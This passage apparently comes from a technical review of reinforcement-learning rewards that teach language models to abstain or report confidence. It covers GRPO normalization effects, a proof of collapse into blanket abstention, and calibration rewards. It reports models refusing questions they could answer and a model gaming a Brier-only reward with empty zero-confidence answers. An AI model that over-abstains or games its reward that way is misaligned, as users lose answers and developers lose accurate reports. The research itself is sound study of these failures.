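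| Supervised training on answers only | 16.3% | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| R-Tuning | 2.4% | 6.4% | 91.3% |
| TruthRL | 84.6% | 12.7% | 2.7% |

The R-Tuned model abstained on at least 74% of the problems, even though it had solved them before training. The abstention labels are probably not the only cause, because supervised training without them also severely damaged the model's math performance. TruthRL trained the model to abstain on CRAG without making it abstain on problems it could solve.

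### Changing the abstention score

Wei and colleagues also trained Llama with abstention scores of −0.5 and +0.5. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) instead keeps the abstention score at 0 and varies the error penalty. The two approaches are equivalent in GRPO, where an abstention score of +0.5 with an error penalty of 1 produces the same advantages as a score of 0 with a penalty of 3.

The results below are for CRAG with retrieval. The last three columns give each model's score per 100 questions under each of the three rules, which shows whether training with a rule produced the best model for that rule.

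| Trained with | Answer threshold | Correct / wrong / abstained | Score at s = −0.5 | Score at s = 0 | Score at s = +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7 / 26.9 / 15.4 | 23.1 | 30.8 | 38.5 |
| s = 0 | 0.5 | 56.6 / 19.4 / 24.0 | 25.2 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| s = +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5 / 15.8 / 33.7 | 17.9 | 34.7 | 51.6 |

The model abstained more when abstention scored higher, as the payoffs predict. But penalizing abstention mostly produced confabulation. When the score for abstaining was lowered from 0 to −0.5, abstentions fell by 8.6 points, while correct answers rose by 1.1 points and wrong answers by 7.5. Only about one in eight of the extra answers was right, far below even the new threshold of 0.25. The penalty made the model attempt questions it had been declining without giving it the knowledge to answer them. As a result, when both models are scored with s = −0.5, the one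 trained with that value scores lower than the one trained with s = 0.

Raising the abstention score s from 0 to +0.5 removed 6.1 points of correct answers and 3.6 points of wrong ones. About 63% of the removed answers were correct, so the change is a loss at a threshold of 0.5 and a gain at 0.75. Wei and colleagues prefer s = 0 because it gives the highest "truthfulness" score, which is accuracy minus error rate and so also counts abstention as zero. If each abstention is worth half a correct answer, the model trained with s = +0.5 is better. They recalculated truthfulness with other values for abstention, but only to compare TruthRL with other methods.

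The abstention score had much less effect when Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment. Across the same three scores, coverage varied by less than five percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. The exception was Llama on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity. Its coverage was 38.2% at s = −0.5 and 45.5% at s = +0.5, although a higher abstention score should lower coverage.

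Lower abstention scores (s) were also tested on Qwen2.5-7B. At s = −1, where abstentions and wrong answers score the same, the model answered almost everything. At s = −0.9, coverage dropped abruptly, although the answer threshold is only 0.05. Raising s further changed coverage little.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably explains much of this. Suppose a group of five, the size Zhang and colleagues used, contains four wrong answers and one abstention. At s = −1, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. At s = −0.9, the abstention gets an advantage of +2, the same as at s = +0.5, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap when a group contains only two different rewards. The exact abstention score matters only in groups that contain correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

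Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, left out the division, and their results roughly matched what the rewards would predict. They used GSM8K to train a small Qwen model that was right about 70% of the time when it answered. Such a model earns more reward by answering everything than by abstaining on everything as long as the error penalty is below 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3. After training, the model still answered most problems at a penalty of about 3, but at about 9 it answered at most a fifth of them. It may have switched to abstaining at a higher penalty than predicted because its accuracy improved during training.

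### Labelling unknown questions in advance

A grader could also use a list of the questions the model cannot answer. Wei and colleagues tested this with the labels they had made for R-Tuning. On a question labelled unknown, an abstention earned +1 and any other response earned −1.

With the binary reward, the labels reduced Llama's error rate on CRAG with retrieval from 39.5% to 30.6% and its accuracy from 60.3% to 58.0%. With the ternary reward, they raised the error rate from 19.4% to 21.9% and reduced accuracy from 56.6% to 54.6%. Wei and colleagues suggest that the labels went out of date as the model learned.

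The advantages support this explanation. When the groups for an unknown question contain only wrong answers and abstentions, the labels produce the same advantages as the ordinary ternary reward. The labels make a difference only once the model starts finding the right answer, which then receives a reward of −1.

### Smaller models and other tasks

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the abstention score on two smaller models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B-Instruct. The questions came from MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" added as a fifth option. Correct answers earned +1 and wrong answers −1. The models were trained with GRPO on about 8,000 questions, with eight responses sampled for each, but tested on only about 100, so differences of ten points could be due to chance.

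| Abstention score | Answer threshold | Granite: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| +0.3 | 0.65 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

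At s = −0.5, the threshold equals the chance of guessing one of four options correctly, so a blind guess earns as much on average as abstaining. Neither model abstained at this setting.

Granite's abstention rate jumped from 7% to 78% between s = −0.25 and s = 0. Before training, about 48% of Granite's answers were right, just under the threshold for answering at s = 0, while about 71% of Qwen's were right. At s = +0.3, Granite abstained on everything, which earns 30 points per 100 questions. The version trained with s = 0 would have earned about 32 under the same rule, so Granite lost only about 2 points per 100 questions by giving up its remaining answers.

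Jha and colleagues conclude that scores from about −0.25 to 0.3 reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy. Qwen's results offer limited support for this conclusion. At s = 0, its error rate was almost the same as before training, but its accuracy was nearly ten points lower. Its errors fell sharply only at s = +0.3, where its correct answers fell by about as much as its wrong ones.

They also find that the larger model does better with a reward for abstaining, but Granite and Qwen differ in more than size. TruthRL's results within the Qwen2.5 family are better evidence about the effect of size. On CRAG with retrieval, the 3B model abstained on 45.7% of the questions after training, and its accuracy fell from 45.1% to 38.1%. The 32B model abstained on 23.6%, and its accuracy rose from 56.2% to 58.2%.

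Jha and colleagues also trained Granite on MATH, whose difficult mathematics problems require a written answer. Before training, the model abstained on only 0.03% of them, so about one group in 400 would have contained an abstention. Reinforcement learning with s = −0.25 raised accuracy from 46% to 66%, but the trained model never abstained.

They then tried teaching the model to abstain through supervised training before reinforcement learning. One version used "I don't know" as the answer for a random 30% of the examples, and another used it for the questions Granite had got wrong, as R-Tuning does.

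On MATH, the random version with s = −0.5 produced 35% correct answers, 26% wrong answers and 39% abstentions. Jha and colleagues note that this halves the untrained model's errors while lowering accuracy by about ten percentage points. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, however, correct answers fell by 31 percentage points and wrong answers by only 8.

With the R-Tuning version, Granite's abstention rate on MedMCQA stayed between 4% and 8% for every score from −0.5 to +0.1. On MATH, the abstention rate was very sensitive to the score, and the model had also lost much of its ability to solve the problems. At s = −0.95, it abstained on 5.4% of the problems but solved only 25.2%. At s = 0, the score TruthRL uses, it abstained on 96.1% and solved 1.9%.

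## How training can turn an error penalty into blanket abstention

An error penalty meant to discourage guessing can train a model to decline questions it would answer correctly more than 90% of the time. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, prove that gradient training can have this result even when the scoring rule is sound. An agent that weighed each question separately would answer whenever its chance of being correct exceeded λ/(1 + λ). Gradient training instead adjusts parameters shared across many questions to raise the average reward, which can lead the model to abstain on everything.

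### Three conditions for a collapse

Suppose λ is 4.5, so the answer threshold is 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82. In the training set, 80% of the questions are hard, and the model gets 25% of them right. The other 20% are easy, and it gets 95% of them right. Answering a hard question then scores 5.5 × 0.25 − 4.5 = −3.125 on average, and answering an easy one scores +0.725.

| Policy | Hard questions | Easy questions | Average over all questions |
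|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | −3.125 | +0.725 | −2.355 |
| Abstain on everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer only the easy questions | 0 | +0.725 | +0.145 |

Training can collapse into blanket abstention only if answering every question loses points on average, as it does here. This happens whenever the model's overall accuracy is below the threshold, so it depends on both the model and the penalty. If Claude Fable 5.1 never abstained on AA-Omniscience, its accuracy would be between 68% and 78%. Training it on such questions would meet the condition at λ = 4.5 but not at λ = 1.

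The questions must also share internal parameters. Che and colleagues model the decision to answer as a gate that opens with probability

$$\pi = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-v}}, \qquad v = c_0 + c_1\varphi$$

where φ is an internal signal of confidence that differs between questions and lies between 0 and 1. The constant c₀ is the same for every question. Lowering it makes the model answer fewer hard questions, which raises the average reward, but it closes the gate on easy questions too. If every question had its own v, training would settle on the right decision for nearly all of them.

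The limits on φ matter because the confidence signal can outweigh a very negative c₀ only when c₁ is large. When Che and colleagues removed the limits in a simulation, the model escaped the collapse and recovered the best policy.

Finally, abstaining must be a discrete action that the model takes during training. An abstention earns 0 whether or not the model would have answered correctly, so the rewards of a model that only abstains don't show that it could easily score higher by answering some questions. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the collapse in the models that the proof covers.

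### Why the KL anchor does not prevent it

The KL anchor weakens at the point where it is needed to keep the model from suddenly switching to abstention.

If answering a question earns m points on average, the expected reward is πm. A small change in v changes π by π(1 − π) times as much, so the reward pushes v with a force of π(1 − π)m. Che and colleagues show that the anchor contains the same factor:

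$$\frac{d}{dv}\,\text{KL} = \pi(1-\pi)\,(v - v_0)$$

Here v₀ is the starting value of v. In words, the anchor's pull is the distance the gate has moved, multiplied by a factor that vanishes as the answer probability approaches zero. With an anchor coefficient β, the total force on v is

$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\big[\,m - \beta(v - v_0)\,\big]$$

The table applies this formula to the example above, simplified so that all questions have the same v. The model starts with an answer probability of 0.88, and β is 0.04, as in *DeepSeekMath*.

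| Answer probability | π(1 − π) | Push from the reward | Pull from the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.106 | −0.249 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.589 | +0.020 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | −0.023 | +0.0026 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | −0.000235 | +0.000045 |

The two forces balance only when the probability of answering falls to about 10⁻²⁵. The model would stop producing any answers for the grader to score long before that.

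A very large β would prevent the collapse, but the divergence penalty for complete abstention is finite. In the example, the divergence between never answering and answering 88% of the time is ln(1/0.12), or 2.12. At β = 0.04, the penalty subtracts 0.085 points, while abstaining on everything raises the average reward by 2.07. Che and colleagues give 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range for β.

The direction of the divergence also matters. The usual anchor averages over the trained model's responses, while the reverse version averages over the starting model's. Those still include many answers, so the pull toward answering does not fade as the trained model abstains more. In the example, the reverse version would hold the answer probability at about 1.5%, which is above zero but still far too low for the easy questions.

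### Why the average reward rises

A developer who watches only the reward would see steady improvement. Once answers are rare, the answer probability falls at a rate proportional to its own square, because the model is penalized less often and each penalty lowers the probability by less. The probability is then roughly proportional to 1/t after training time t. The average reward is the answer probability times a negative score, so it rises towards zero at the same pace.

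In the example, the reward rises from −2.07 to almost 0. The best possible policy earns 0.145, so a model that answers nothing still gets about 93% of the possible improvement. Measuring coverage on questions the model can answer would expose the problem immediately.

The collapse can be temporary. The weight on the confidence signal keeps growing, but only in proportion to the logarithm of training time, and it can eventually get the model to answer easy questions again. Che and colleagues show that the time this takes grows exponentially with the weight required.

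### How GRPO replaces the chosen penalty

The collapse does not depend on GRPO, but GRPO adds a separate fault by dividing by the group's standard deviation. When answers are rare, a group that contains any answer usually contains just one, such as a group of eight with one answer and seven abstentions.

| The single answer | λ | Its reward | Group mean | Standard deviation | Its advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
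| Correct | any | +1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 |
| Wrong | 1 | −1 | −0.125 | 0.331 | −2.65 |
| Wrong | 4.5 | −4.5 | −0.563 | 1.488 | −2.65 |
| Wrong | 9 | −9 | −1.125 | 2.976 | −2.65 |

The size of the penalty cancels, as it does in any group with only two different rewards. If the model is right with probability q, the answer's average advantage is 2.65(2q − 1), which is positive whenever q is above 0.5. At λ = 4.5 the intended threshold is 0.82, but the effective threshold in this regime is 0.5, the same as for λ = 1.

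For a question the model gets right 70% of the time, answering loses 0.65 points on average under the chosen rule, yet GRPO still encourages answering. Once answers are common enough that a group contains several, the penalty takes effect again and discourages answering. The answer rate on such questions settles where the two effects balance, at a level roughly proportional to 1/G, where G is the group size. Group size therefore affects how often the model guesses more than λ does.

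Some training methods, such as the GRPO variant DAPO, discard groups in which every response earns the same reward and sample new ones until the batch is full. This does not fix a model that mostly abstains. At an answer probability of 0.001, 99.2% of groups of eight contain only abstentions. Discarding those groups makes the average update about 125 times larger, but filling the batch takes about 125 times as many samples, so the model moves just as far in the same direction for the same number of sampled responses. The anchor is applied once per update, so over those samples it is also applied 125 times less often. Only a different score or a different way of computing the advantage can change the outcome.

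### Experiments on Qwen models

Che and colleagues tested the theory on two sizes of Qwen2.5, using short factual questions and a threshold of 0.82. To meet the first condition, they built a training set in which the model got 15–35% of the answers right on four-fifths of the questions and at least 90% on the rest. They also restricted the first token of each response to one that began an answer or one that declined and ended the response, so they could directly read the model's probability of answering. Their training method did not divide by the standard deviation, which rules out that fault as an explanation for the results.

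A control run removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same, including the anchor. The table shows the median answer probability on 500 held-out questions that the model could answer.

| Run | Start | Step 10 | Step 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model, full reward (three runs) | 1.000 | 0.004–0.008 | at most 0.00002 |
| 1.5B model, control (three runs) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
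| 7B model, full reward (one run) | 0.555 | near 0 | 1.0 |
| 7B model, control (one run) | 0.555 | 0.930 | 1.000 |

The 1.5B model could still answer the questions correctly. When the researchers forced it to answer each one 256 times, its average accuracy stayed between 0.94 and 0.97 throughout training. The control shows that losses on hard questions led the model to abstain on easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient was exactly zero and the anchor gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the reward gradient in the control had a magnitude of 108.

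The 7B model was more cautious from the start. When given the option to abstain, it answered only about half of the questions it could answer. Its answer probability still collapsed within ten steps and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. It partly recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943. The median returned to 1.0 but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model still abstained often on a sizeable minority of the questions. This was a single run, so the timing of the recovery could easily be luck.

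The evidence for the altered penalty comes from a smaller experiment, in which Che and colleagues trained only a four-parameter gate attached to a frozen model. When answers were rare, the push on the gate did not depend on λ at any setting they tried. So many groups were uninformative from the first step that the sampling budget ran out before they could run the planned comparison with discarded groups, so the argument about discarded groups rests on the proof and on exact calculations.

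### How far the result reaches

Other training runs fit the first condition fairly well. *Honesty over Accuracy* describes training Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles with a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. With no error penalty, the model solved about 84% of the puzzles, so answering everything would gain points at any λ below about 5.25. With λ between 1 and 5, the trained models abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. With λ = 20, the model abstained on everything. With λ = 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80 and fell back to 10% by step 300. This resembles the 7B model's collapse and escape, but it happened much faster.

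Jha and colleagues found a similar division. Granite's answers were initially right less often than the threshold required, and at the highest abstention score it came to abstain on everything. Qwen, which started above the threshold, did not. Gao and colleagues also report models falling into an "abstention trap" under fixed rewards.

Meeting the condition does not always cause a lasting collapse. *Honesty over Accuracy* reports training Qwen3.5-4B on difficult math problems, where the version trained without a penalty got 88.6% right and 11.4% wrong. At λ = 10, a model with that accuracy would lose points by answering everything, yet the version trained with that penalty abstained on only 34% of the problems and got 2.75% wrong. The researchers chose each version by its validation reward, so a temporary collapse could have gone unnoticed.

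TruthRL is the most prominent apparent counterexample, because its ternary reward reduced errors without causing blanket abstention. Che and colleagues point out that it uses λ = 1, so replacing the chosen penalty with 1 changes nothing. They add that its training data may not have met the first condition. Llama's results support this, since on CRAG with retrieval it gave more correct answers than wrong ones before training, so answering already had a slightly positive average reward. Qwen abstained heavily without retrieval, where its accuracy was much lower, and that result is harder to count as a success.

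The experiments leave considerable doubt about whether the collapse would occur in ordinary training. They cover one model family, short factual questions and a data mix designed to produce the effect. The proof for complete responses assumes that answers and refusals use separate parameters, which an ordinary language model does not have. The Qwen runs show that the collapse can occur without that separation, but only with a designated decision at the first token. The study did not test free-form abstentions, where a model might reason for several paragraphs before abstaining.

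### Replacing abstention with a confidence report

Che and colleagues propose removing the option to abstain during training. The model must answer every question and report its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. After training, the developer withholds any answer whose reported confidence falls below a threshold.

To train the report, they use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the reported confidence and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Reporting 0.9 costs 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability q of being right, the average cost is

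$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2$$

which is lowest when c = q. For a model that is right 70% of the time, reporting 0.7 costs 0.21 on average, while reporting 0.5 costs 0.25 and reporting 1 costs 0.30. A scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper.

The gradient on the reported confidence c is 2(q − c), where q is the model's actual accuracy. It doesn't include the factor π(1 − π), which shrinks the gradient when the probability of answering, π, is near zero. If a model reports 0.01 confidence on questions it gets right 95% of the time, training pushes that report up strongly, but it would barely raise a 0.01 probability of answering them. The developer can also change the confidence threshold for answering without retraining, for example using 0.5 for trivia and 0.9 for medical questions.

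Used alone, the Brier score has the loophole that Kalai and colleagues noted in confidence tests: wrong answers given with zero confidence score perfectly. The reward therefore needs a separate term for correctness, with weight α:

$$r = \alpha \cdot [\text{correct}] + 1 - \text{Brier score}$$

When the reported confidence matches q, the expected reward is 1 + (α − 1)q + q². The table shows how this reward changes as accuracy increases.

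| Chance of being correct | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 1.81 | 2.71 |

Without the correctness term, a model with a 30% chance of being right gets a higher reward by lowering that chance to zero. When the term's weight α is 1, higher accuracy always increases the reward, but the incentive vanishes as accuracy q approaches 0, so a model that almost never solves a problem gains very little from improving. Any α above 1 keeps the incentive positive at every accuracy, and Che and colleagues used 2.

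They used this reward to train the same Qwen models on the same mix of questions. At the 1.5B size, coverage at the 0.82 threshold rose from 0.47 to between 0.78 and 0.81, accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.69, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. The single 7B run ended with coverage of 0.98, accuracy of 0.94 and a Brier score of 0.05.

These runs avoided the collapse, but they give less evidence about whether the models learned to tell good answers from bad ones. A model that is right 69% of the time and reports a confidence of 0.69 on every question has a Brier score of 0.21, slightly better than the 1.5B result. At 94% accuracy, reporting a constant confidence of 0.94 would give a score of 0.056. If the accuracy and Brier figures cover the same questions, most of the improvement in the Brier score came from better answers.

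A small linear component also read the models' confidence from their internal activity, rather than the models stating it in words. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gives a reason for caution about stated confidence because, as its title indicates, the number a model reports reflects how committed it is to an answer more than whether the answer is right.

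### Training models to state their confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had already trained stated confidence directly in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier score, which is equivalent to α = 1. The model reasons, answers, discusses what could be wrong with its answer and then states its confidence as a number.

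They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, from which the researchers had removed none, one or both of those needed to answer it. They used GRPO without the anchor and without dividing by the standard deviation. To calculate the calibration error in the table, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The ranking score is the probability that a correct answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

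| Version | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking score | Accuracy on six other sets | Calibration error on those sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Binary reward plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
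| Brier score only | 0% | 0.00 | – | 0% | 0.00 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. The last row confirms that rewarding calibration alone is dangerous. Training started from the model with 63% accuracy and soon produced empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Weighting correctness and the Brier score equally was enough to avoid this, so the stricter requirement of α > 1 may matter mainly for questions the model almost never gets right.

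Low calibration error does not guarantee useful abstention. A model that reports its average accuracy as its confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated, but no confidence threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The ranking score is more informative here, and RLCR's 0.69 is only moderately above chance. On math problems, RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost the same accuracy, but its ranking score was 0.67, compared with 0.78 for a separate confidence model. The gains also varied by model, and with Qwen3-8B the calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

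Damani and colleagues also trained a model with a ternary reward that gave 0.5 for abstaining, and the model's calibration error was 0.31. That comparison is unfair, because the ternary reward didn't train the model to report confidence, and the researchers told it never to abstain during testing.

### Averaging over all thresholds

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a ByteDance paper first released in December 2025, arrived at nearly the same reward from a different starting point. The researchers wanted one model that would adjust to any threshold a user chose. They first put a random threshold t in each training prompt and set the error penalty to t/(1 − t), following the open-rubric proposal of Kalai and colleagues.

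This failed. The Qwen3-4B model they trained on math problems abstained at about the same rate whatever threshold the prompt stated, and too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers carried no penalty. Che and colleagues' first condition may explain this. The penalty t/(1 − t) has an infinite average over thresholds from 0 to 1, so a model that ignores the stated threshold loses points by answering everything unless it is always right. GRPO's normalization would have reduced the largest penalties without changing their sign.

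*Honesty over Accuracy* reports a milder version of the same failure. When the prompt stated a penalty between 0 and 10, a single model's abstention rate varied by 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across models trained separately for each penalty.

Wu and colleagues then asked the model for a confidence p and calculated the reward it would have earned at every possible threshold. At threshold t, a correct answer earns +1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, and the model answers only if p is at least t. With all thresholds equally likely, the average reward is

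$$2p \cdot [\text{correct}] - p^2 = [\text{correct}] - (p - [\text{correct}])^2$$

The RLCR reward, which is a correctness reward minus the Brier score, equals the ternary reward averaged over all abstention scores from −1 to +1. The difference is that under RLCR the model reports its confidence as a number instead of choosing whether to abstain.

The result was tested on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. The main measure, the gain, is the logarithm of the factor by which filtering answers by a confidence threshold improves the ratio of correct to wrong answers, averaged over all thresholds.

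| Model | Accuracy without abstaining | Ranking score | Calibration error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29.1% | 0.715 | 0.632 | 0.084 |
| Qwen3-4B, binary reward | 36.1% | 0.786 | 0.560 | 0.101 |
| Qwen3-4B, one confidence per answer | 39.5% | 0.902 | 0.177 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3-4B, one confidence per step | 38.5% | 0.883 | 0.166 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3-4B, confidence from PPO's reward predictor | 38.7% | 0.881 | 0.061 | 1.202 |
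| GPT-5, prompted for its confidence | 68.0% | 0.706 | 0.160 | 0.207 |

The small model's gain is much larger than GPT-5's (0.806 versus 0.207), but GPT-5 is still more reliable. Thresholding multiplies the small model's ratio of correct to wrong answers by about 2.2, to 1.4, and multiplies GPT-5's by only 1.2, to 2.6. The result shows that a small model can learn to recognize its mistakes without learning to solve the problems.

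The largest gain came without any confidence training, from the second network that PPO already trains to predict the reward. Its predictions worked as a confidence score on math but less well on the factual questions of SimpleQA, where their calibration error was 0.665, against 0.459 for the model trained to state one confidence per answer. Wu and colleagues describe that model's calibration as comparable to that of frontier models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.451. But their model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, so an error of 0.459 implies an average stated confidence of roughly 50%. At a threshold of 0.5, it would still give many wrong answers.

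If a model gave a confidence for each step, it could flag one doubtful claim without withholding the whole response. Because the training data included grades only for final answers, Wu and colleagues had to combine the step confidences into one number. Multiplying them let the model stay overconfident about each step, since ten steps at 80% multiply to 11%. Using the lowest confidence instead forced the model to identify a weak step and raised the ranking score for individual claims from 0.741 to 0.788.

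Training a model to report its confidence does not always work better than training it directly to abstain. On the difficult math problems in *Honesty over Accuracy*, a model trained in the style of RLCR matched the ternary-reward models when errors carried no penalty but scored lower at every nonzero penalty, especially the high ones. The researchers suggest that in long reasoning, the model chooses whether to abstain before it has a finished answer to be confident about, as it decides whether more searching or checking is worthwhile. A ternary reward trains that decision for the given penalty, while a confidence report covers only the answer the model eventually reaches.

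## Penalizing abstention only on questions the model could answer

A fixed abstention score gives a model the same score for saying "I don't know" about an obscure chemist's birthday as about the capital of France. Several training schemes make the score depend on the question, so that a model loses points for abstaining when it should have answered and earns points for abstaining otherwise. To tell these cases apart, some developers label each training question as answerable or unanswerable, while others check whether any of the model's sampled answers are correct. When a question has an answer the model doesn't know, the first method penalizes abstaining and the second rewards it.

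### Math problems with missing information

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) found in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* that ordinary reinforcement learning on math problems made four open-weight models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters abstain less. They trained the models on answerable competition problems and rewarded only correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models abstained on 1% or less after training.

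To counter this, they had OpenAI's o3-mini turn solvable problems into unanswerable ones, for example by deleting a key condition or making it vague. In one original problem, consecutive whole numbers starting at 1 are written on a blackboard and one is erased. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The altered version omits that the numbers start at 1. Given this version, a model trained only on solvable problems assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. A model whose training included some altered problems responded that the first number and the count were both unknown, and abstained.

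Shi and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for correctly answering a solvable problem or abstaining on an altered one, and 0 for everything else. The table compares ordinary training with training in which altered problems replaced 10% of the data.

| Model | Abstained on altered problems | Abstained on unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy on GSM8K | Accuracy on AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
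| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

The smallest model learned to abstain on most unanswerable questions only when altered problems made up 30% of the data.

The only answerable questions in the test were math problems. Every factual question was unanswerable, so a model that had learned to abstain on all factual questions would have scored 100% on them. Shi and colleagues therefore go too far when they take the factual results as evidence that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge.

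The labels are also imperfect. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's alterations by hand and judged 86.93% of them valid. If an alteration leaves a problem solvable, the correct answer earns 0 and "I don't know" earns 1.

### Adding a penalty to the label

Under this reward, abstaining on a solvable problem scores 0, the same as a wrong answer. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) deducted a point for such abstentions in *Abstain-R1*. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to imitate 4,600 worked examples, then used GRPO on the problems from Shi and colleagues, about 30% of which are unanswerable.

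| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | 0.3, or 1 if the model also explains correctly what is missing |

A second language model judges the explanation by comparing it with a reference. Answers and abstentions can both earn another point for correct formatting, so this point does not affect the choice between them.

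Suppose the model thinks a question is answerable with probability a, and that its answer would then be right with probability p. Let k be the penalty for abstaining on an answerable question and u the credit for abstaining on an unanswerable one. Answering earns ap on average, while abstaining earns (1 − a)u − ak. Answering therefore pays when

$$a > \frac{u}{u + p + k}$$

The table gives this minimum probability for a model with p = 0.5.

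| Penalty k | Model can explain what is missing (u = 1) | Model cannot explain it (u = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

If a model suspects that something is missing but cannot identify it, then under the full penalty it should answer unless it is at least 83% sure that the question is unanswerable.

If the model is certain that a question is answerable, its chance of being right doesn't affect whether it should answer. Any answer scores at least 0 and abstaining scores −1, so the model scores higher by making up an author for an obscure novel than by abstaining. In the terms used earlier, λ is 0, s is −1 and the answer threshold is −1. The scheme discourages confabulation about questions that have no answer, but encourages it when a question has an answer that the model hasn't learned.

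Liang and colleagues compared three penalties on a test set drawn from several subjects. All figures are percentages.

| Version | Answerable: correct / wrong / abstained | Unanswerable: abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8 / 32.4 / 18.8 | 9.4 |
| No penalty | 46.1 / 17.7 / 36.2 | 82.4 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 57.1 / 20.1 / 22.8 | 63.9 |
| Penalty of 1 | 57.2 / 22.4 / 20.4 | 68.1 |

The starting model abstained twice as often on answerable questions as on unanswerable ones, and all three trained versions are far better at distinguishing the two kinds of question.

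The half-point penalty raised correct answers by 11 percentage points and wrong answers by 2.4 points compared with no penalty. Doubling the penalty raised correct answers by another 0.1 points and wrong answers by another 2.3. The doubling probably had so little effect because GRPO's normalization cancels the size of the penalty in groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions.

The model abstained on more unanswerable questions under the larger penalty (68.1% against 63.9%). Given the payoffs, a larger penalty should make the model answer more of these questions too, so the difference may be due to chance.

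Liang and colleagues conclude that the training preserves performance on answerable questions. This is true relative to the starting model, but not relative to a model trained with the unanswerable questions left out of the reinforcement learning. That model got 67.5% of the answerable questions right and abstained on only 0.5%. With the full method, abstention on these questions was about 20 percentage points higher and accuracy was 10.3 points lower, so roughly half of the added abstentions replaced correct answers.

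### Using the model's own answers as the test

GRPO already samples and grades several responses to each question, which gives a rough measure of whether the model can answer it. In KARL, Gao and colleagues' method, the reward for abstaining depends on whether any of the eight responses in the group is correct.

| Response | At least one correct response in the group | No correct response in the group |
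|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1 | – |
| Wrong answer | −1 | −1 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | +1 |

The test doesn't require labeling questions in advance, and it stays current as the model learns. TruthRL tried fixed labels for questions the model couldn't answer, but they apparently went out of date during training.

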